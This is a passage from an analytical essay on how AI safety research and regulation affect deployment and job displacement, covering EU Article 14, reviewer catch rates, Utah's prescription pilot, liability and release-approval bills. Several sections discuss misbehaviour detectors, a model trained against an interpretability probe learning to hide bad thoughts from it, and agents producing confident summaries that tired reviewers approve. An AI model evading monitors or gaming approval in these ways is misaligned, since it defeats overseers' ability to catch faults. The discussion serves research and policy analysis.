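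Soares is more favourable to theoretical research, partly because he thinks more of it has to happen in sequence. He adds that unusual research is less likely to shorten timelines, but if it does, it could shorten them by more because other people are less likely to have the same idea soon afterwards. A commenter warned that such judgments are so uncertain that people can easily conclude their own work is beneficial. The warning also applies to Soares, whose institute was long known for theoretical work.

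### Standards that only cautious firms adopt

A 2026 forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that safety research can backfire by slowing the wrong companies. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) It starts from four premises:

- Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
- High safety standards slow a company down.
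- Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong political pressure, mainly cautious companies adopt new standards.

If researchers keep finding that more safeguards are necessary, cautious companies add them and fall behind reckless ones. On this view, when policy is weak, strong research is worse than weak research, because weak research at least leaves cautious companies able to compete. The best combination is strong research with strong policy, so the post recommends spending more on policy work, ideally without cutting research budgets.

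Safety is a commercial disadvantage in this argument but an advantage in the argument about faster automation. The two arguments mostly apply to different work. An extra month of testing slows a company down, and a reckless rival may skip it. But even that rival will want a method that reduces factual errors, because it improves the product.

The post calls its second premise perhaps its weakest. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before suggests that a company with a reputation for caution can also move quickly. But if the premise holds for a particular standard, researchers could do more good by reducing the work needed to meet that standard than by adding another one. Halving the time a test takes reduces the disadvantage of the companies that run it, and may persuade others to run it too.

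### Work that is hard to offset

In Trammell's model of risk compensation, developers can respond to safety work by taking more risk. He therefore recommends safety work in areas where developers need a long time to turn extra safety into more dangerous systems, since everyone is safer in the meantime. He also favours work that is more effective than developers believe, because they respond to the risk they perceive.

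Trammell's advice to make moderately capable systems safer conflicts with the comparison rule, as he acknowledges. Companies are about to sell those systems and already have reasons to fix them, so outside researchers may speed up the fixes very little. The best targets would be faults that customers don't notice in widely used systems, because companies have little reason to remove those faults and can't easily deploy the systems much more widely.

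His warning matters most where companies are holding back a release. *Have we already lost?* reports that Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public in 2026 because people might use it to exploit software vulnerabilities. A safeguard against that misuse would have led to an earlier release, so the safeguard's value would have depended on how well it worked once many people tried to get around it.

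### Five research agendas

| Research agenda | Would companies do it soon anyway? | Likely effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing factual errors | Yes | Sooner |
| Reducing sycophancy in personal advisers | Probably not | Small, and possibly slower |
| Detecting hidden misbehaviour | Mostly not | Sooner for systems that pass, later for those that fail |
| Evaluation | Partly | Depends on the results |
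| Interpretability | Partly | Unclear |

Researchers who mainly want to reduce factual errors have the strongest reason to change direction, since companies already pay for that work and it often removes the need for review. The work may also conflict with another alignment goal. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) proposes testing whether methods that reduce made-up answers also give models abilities useful for deceiving people.

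Reducing sycophancy in personal advisers looks better under the rule, because many customers like being flattered and few people are paid to check for it. Companies can already reduce sycophancy with simple instructions, so it would be more useful to study how a model can disagree with users without losing them, or to publish comparisons that embarrass companies whose models flatter users.

Detecting hidden misbehaviour could do a lot of good and a lot of harm. Suppose banks would otherwise start trusting ten payment agents without human review in two years. A detector available today clears seven of them and finds problems in the other three. The banks replace the reviewers of those seven two years early, and either keep reviewing the other three or stop using them. If one of those three could have caused a disaster, the detector is probably worth the earlier loss of jobs. If the detector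 clears the dangerous agent by mistake, it only leads the banks to stop reviewing that agent two years sooner.

Evaluation carries a similar risk, since a good result may persuade a company to drop review. Researchers can limit this risk by designing tests that systems often fail, and by stating how much harm a system that passes could still cause. Tests can also reveal unexpected dangers, which is why Trammell favours them.

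Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the hardest agenda to judge. In December 2022 researchers published H3, a language model design whose computation grows more slowly with text length than that of attention, the usual method. Doubling a text from 1,000 to 2,000 words quadruples the computation for attention but increases it only about 2.2 times for H3's method. They credited Anthropic's interpretability research as an inspiration, according to *Interpretability externalities case study*. A commenter replied that such designs had not contributed to the best models. More broadly, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits close study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements.

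In the discussion of H3, one participant argued that interpretability researchers should study models' values directly, because general knowledge about how models work will help capabilities first. Another replied that broad research can reveal problems nobody knew to look for. The narrower approach seems better when a researcher has a specific fault in mind, such as deception, but it can't entirely replace exploration.

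*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applies interpretability to reliability. It uses signals inside a model that relate to factuality as rewards in training, to reduce made-up answers. Goodfire, the company behind the work, reports that the training had no unwanted side effects and that the probe reading those signals still works as a monitor afterwards.

*Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the worry that a model trained against such a detector could learn to have the same bad thoughts in a form the detector misses. Its author isn't sure that this danger applies to Goodfire's approach. If it does, the method would make the product more reliable but weaken a tool for catching hidden misbehaviour, which is a poor trade under the rule. To check, researchers could keep a second detector out of training and test whether it still gives the same results as the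 first.

### Does it help to withhold results?

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* recommends sharing work that could greatly advance capabilities with a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. It argues that a few publications will have most of the impact, so five harmless papers are little evidence that a sixth, more important one will be harmless.

The researchers it consulted disagreed. Soares would like a large interpretability community that shares results internally and promises not to use them to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, wants a thriving public field and thinks newcomers worry far too much about advancing capabilities, since a first project is very unlikely to do so. He and Stephen Casper suggested that if a result would be too dangerous to publish, the researcher should probably have worked on something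 else.

Whether secrecy helps depends on how much of the safety benefit a small group can produce. Suppose publishing a method would bring $20 million of safety benefits and do $12 million of harm, for a net gain of $8 million. If researchers instead share it only within a private group, and leaks still cause $2.4 million of harm, the group has to produce at least 52% of the safety benefit to do as well. A few laboratories might manage that for a method that only they can use, but probably not for a test that thousands of companies should run.

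Secrecy is even less useful against job losses. An AI company that keeps a reliability method to itself can still build it into its products, and its customers can still stop having people review the output. Withholding the method mainly slows competitors, and it prevents outside researchers from finding the method's flaws.

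## Does this strengthen the case for rules on deployment?

Firms that use AI decide when to stop checking its work, and researchers have little say in that decision. So far, firms have kept many reviewers because AI makes errors, without any law requiring them to. If researchers and AI companies remove those errors, governments that still want limits on deployment will have to set them deliberately.

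This argument is strongest where firms don't bear all the harm they cause, because they then stop review when it would still save society more than it costs. A firm that bears all the harm keeps review for as long as it is worthwhile, so it needs no rule.

Unreliability limited deployment only crudely. It held back harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and it did nothing about faults that customers don't notice. But it didn't require legislation, which is slow. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. If a government waits until agents no longer need checking before it starts writing rules, those rules may come years too late.

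### How rules can do harm

Delay does harm wherever AI does a job better than people. If driverless cars would save 3,400 American lives a year, as in the earlier example, a two-year approval process would lead to 6,800 avoidable deaths.

Rules can also protect people whose work could be automated. The Utah board that wanted to suspend the prescription pilot consists largely of doctors, whose profession would lose work to automation. The board may be right that patients could stay on outdated treatment, but a legislature would want evidence from someone with a smaller stake in the outcome.

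A requirement can also outlive its purpose. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, citing the risk of fire. Attendants still fill cars there, although drivers in other states have served themselves for decades. A law requiring human review of AI output could also outlast its usefulness. Reviewing a million items at $4 each costs $4 million. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.1%, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors prevents only 800 of them, which saves $400,000 at $500 per error.

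These objections apply mainly to rules that are permanent or that don't depend on performance. A rule that expires, or relaxes as evidence accumulates, avoids much of the waste.

### What Article 14 requires

The best-known duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risk, autonomy and context.

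Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate.

The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary invoice processing. Article 14 will therefore not apply to much of the office work where employers now keep reviewers because AI is unreliable.

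The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities.

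A company that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make the system easier to oversee.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

How useful a duty of oversight is depends on how well the overseer does the job. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and shows its steps to the user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

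In the first study, people supervised the agent on three tasks at once. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer.

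The next study asked people to judge an agent's finished work from different kinds of summary. They identified wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

The researchers then built a better interface around the checklist and compared it with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. People found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

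Samples this small can't establish a typical catch rate. The participants weren't experts checking familiar work, so an experienced claims clerk might do much better. But half the answers in the last study were wrong, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

The catch rate matters to anyone affected by the errors. At a 3% error rate, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors lets 6,000 errors through per million items, while one who catches 54% lets 13,800 through. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so either reviewer might satisfy it.

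*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewers also get worse with time: "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent asks for approval so often that the user stops reading the requests. The user also loses the skill to judge the underlying work because they no longer do it. They are then badly prepared when a rare and difficult failure needs a person. If the AI company also trains its model on users' approvals, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

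This position paper relies on studies of older automation, research on chatbots and accounts from software developers. It doesn't follow reviewers of agents over months, so the speed of the decline is unknown. Mitchell and her co-authors also reject the idea that alignment will make oversight obsolete. They point out that users can want conflicting things, and that training on people's ratings won't correct faults that the raters like. Both points seem right, but they support oversight in general more than they support checking every invoice.

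Mitchell and colleagues recommend several remedies, including rotating reviewers between tasks, having them record their own view before they see the AI's, and testing them with planted errors. Planted errors would let a regulator require a minimum catch rate, which is more useful than requiring a person to be present. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 72% and 88%. A test using 100 real errors would need about 10,000 items from an agent with a 1% error rate, and somebody else would have to find all the errors. But employers could use tests with planted errors to monitor staff for other purposes.

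### Permission in stages

Under staged permission, a system gets more freedom as people check its record. Utah's prescription pilot is a working example. The state's AI office can waive certain rules by agreement with a company (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The waivers last one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare, so the state has to reconsider them.

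Doctronic's pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, Medical Economics (2026) reports. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor, according to Healthesystems. This safeguard will remain after doctors stop checking every case in advance.

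Accounts differ on when that happens. The draft agreement says that doctors review renewals in advance for the first 250 patients. Axios and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, give the figure as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Spread over 192 drugs, 250 patients is little more than one per drug, far too few to find a fault that affects only one medicine. With 250 renewals in each class, doctors would probably check thousands.

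*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends the stricter approach for software. An organisation should widen an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting evidence from one class towards another, and some actions should always need approval. Utah's ban on renewing prescriptions for controlled substances is similar to that last rule.

Doctors were still signing off on every renewal in July, so it isn't yet clear how safe patients are once doctors step back. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the scheme included pilots by four companies, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. Utah has therefore shown that a government can set up and expand such a scheme, but not yet that the later stages work.

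Those stages depend on small samples. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and doctors check 5% of them, or 50. If a software update raises the error rate to 2%, there is a 36% chance that a month's sample contains no errors. If the rate jumps to 10%, that chance is only 0.5%. Sampling therefore catches a large jump in the error rate quickly but can miss a modest rise for months.

A threshold based on performance, like the one in Utah's agreement with Legion, lets the state choose how reliable a system must be before doctors check less of its work. Research on reliability then helps systems reach the threshold sooner, as Critch expected. The state may want this for ordinary errors, but no realistic number of checked prescriptions would show that a system is safe enough with respect to failures that happen once in 100,000 cases.

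### Liability and insurance

Liability leaves the decision about review to the firm but raises L, the term in the review rule for the firm's own loss from an uncaught error. In the opening section's example, if a court makes the firm pay the full $500 instead of $100, the firm drops review only when the error rate is below 1%, rather than 5%. The firm can then choose the cheapest way to reduce harm, such as keeping the reviewer, buying a better agent or limiting what the agent may do.

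This works only if victims notice the harm, trace it to the firm and sue successfully. If only one in five does, the firm's average loss is back to $100.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends liability without proof of fault to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it won't help someone whose insurer wrongly denies a claim. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

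Insurance can strengthen or weaken the effect of liability, depending on how insurers set premiums. At a 3% error rate, the expected loss per item is $15 without review and $3 with it. If an insurer charges those amounts, a firm saves $12 in premiums by spending $4 on review, so it keeps the reviewer. If the insurer can't tell whether the firm reviews its work, it has to charge the same premium either way. A firm that pays only the first $100 of each loss would then again drop review once the error rate fell to 5%.

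Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from the data company Verisk has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A firm without cover has to bear the losses itself, which gives it another reason to keep people checking the AI's work.

Liability is much weaker against catastrophes because a company can't lose more than it has. In the earlier example of Krueger's ditch, a developer with $10 billion to lose deploys at any risk below 10%, although deployment is good for the world only if the risk is below 0.1%. If compulsory insurance, priced according to risk, made the developer cover $100 billion in damage, it would deploy at any risk below 1%, and that threshold is still too high.

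### Approval before release

Three major proposals in the US Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
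| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Letting the government block dangerous models and requiring its approval before release lead to different results when the evidence is unclear. Suppose evaluators test 100 models, find 80 safe and 2 dangerous, and can't decide about the other 18. The public gets 98 models if the government blocks only those found dangerous, but 80 if it approves only those found safe. Evaluators will often be undecided about rare or hidden faults, so the choice between these rules matters most for the failures that worry alignment researchers.

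A rule on release can also fail to cover how a company uses its models internally. A laboratory could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which may be riskier than selling it. Evaluators inside the company would be better placed to notice this, and limits on capability growth would slow the research directly. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

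Approving a model also does little to protect jobs. An insurer could replace its reviewers with an approved model the next day, because displacement depends on how firms use a model rather than on whether it could cause a catastrophe.

### When a weak standard lowers safety

A badly placed standard can make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example to handle insurance claims. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

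In the simplest version, the developer brings safety to a level x at a cost of x². The specialist raises it to y at a cost of (y − x)², and the product earns y. If they split the revenue equally, the developer's payoff is

y/2 − x²

and the specialist's is

y/2 − (y − x)².

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. The table shows what happens under different legal minimums.

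| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the specialist | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the law sets a minimum of 0.40 for the specialist alone, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.40, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist then does all the safety work and stops at the legal minimum, which leaves the product less safe than it was without the law. A minimum of 0.60 raises safety, but the developer still leaves nearly all the work to the specialist, whose profit disappears.

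Legal minimums for both companies double safety and raise both payoffs. The companies couldn't have reached this result with a promise alone, because the specialist would earn more by cutting back once the developer had done its part. The law makes the promise credible, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form and a fixed split of revenue, there is always some weak minimum for the specialist that backfires. They offer no data on how often real regulators choose such a minimum. The result also depends on customers paying for safety. If customers don't notice a fault, neither company would have reduced it without a law, so a weak minimum can't make matters worse. A strict minimum would reduce the fault but cost both companies money, so they would probably oppose it.

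The paper also says that well-placed rules can improve performance as well as safety. In its main numerical example, however, performance stays the same, because the cost of one doesn't depend on the other. A standard raises both when they are cheaper to build together. Take a single company that earns a + s from performance a and safety s, at a cost of

a² + s² + 2kas.

For a given level of safety s, a company's best choice of performance is a = 0.5 − ks. If k is −0.3, an unregulated company chooses about 0.71 of each, and a minimum safety level of 1 raises performance to 0.80. If k is 0.3, the same minimum cuts performance from 0.38 to 0.20. Process supervision in mathematics looked like an example of negative k. A monitor that slows an agent down is an example of positive k, and a company will add one only if the law or its customers require it.

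### Notice and income support

Workers who lose their jobs need help whether or not the system that replaced them is safe. US law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs. New York State requires 90 days' notice from employers with at least 50 workers. Since March 2025, its form has included a question about whether automation contributed to the layoffs. Employers answer the question themselves and have little reason to say yes.

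Layoff notices also miss much of the problem because they don't cover jobs that companies never advertise. The Danish firms that adopted AI shrank mainly by hiring less. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies to report both layoffs and positions they left unfilled because of AI. Companies would have to decide which unfilled jobs were due to AI, so the figures would be rough.

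Wage insurance suits workers who find a new job at lower pay, as many call-centre workers do. A US programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid workers aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total, and that the programme paid for itself. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

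A version for AI would face the same difficulty as the layoff forms if workers had to prove that AI took their jobs. Covering everyone who loses a job would cost more but require no such proof. Neither version would restore the bargaining power of people who keep their jobs, or the political influence that people could lose through gradual disempowerment.

### Which rules address which harm?

| Instrument | Rare catastrophic failures | Displacement |
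|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Helps if the person can recognise the failure and stop it in time | Preserves some reviewing jobs |
| Staged permission | Little help, because rare failures seldom appear in the checked cases | Delays it until the system qualifies |
| Liability and insurance | Limited by what companies and insurers can pay | Delays it where errors are expensive |
| Approval before release | Helps if evaluators can find the danger | Little effect, apart from any delay |
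| Notice and income support | None | Gives workers time and money |

Some rules would address neither harm. If one employee nominally oversees hundreds of agents and approves whatever they propose, the employer saves nearly as much on wages as it would without oversight, and dangerous actions still get through. A weak standard that applies only to specialists can even increase the risk.

Staged permission and liability can replace unreliability in limiting careless deployment, but they are poor at slowing job losses. Both restrict firms less as AI makes fewer errors, which is when firms can replace the most people. To give workers more time after that point, a government has to limit the pace of automation directly, for example with the kind of tax that Beraja and Zorzi's model supports, even though this delays the use of systems that work.
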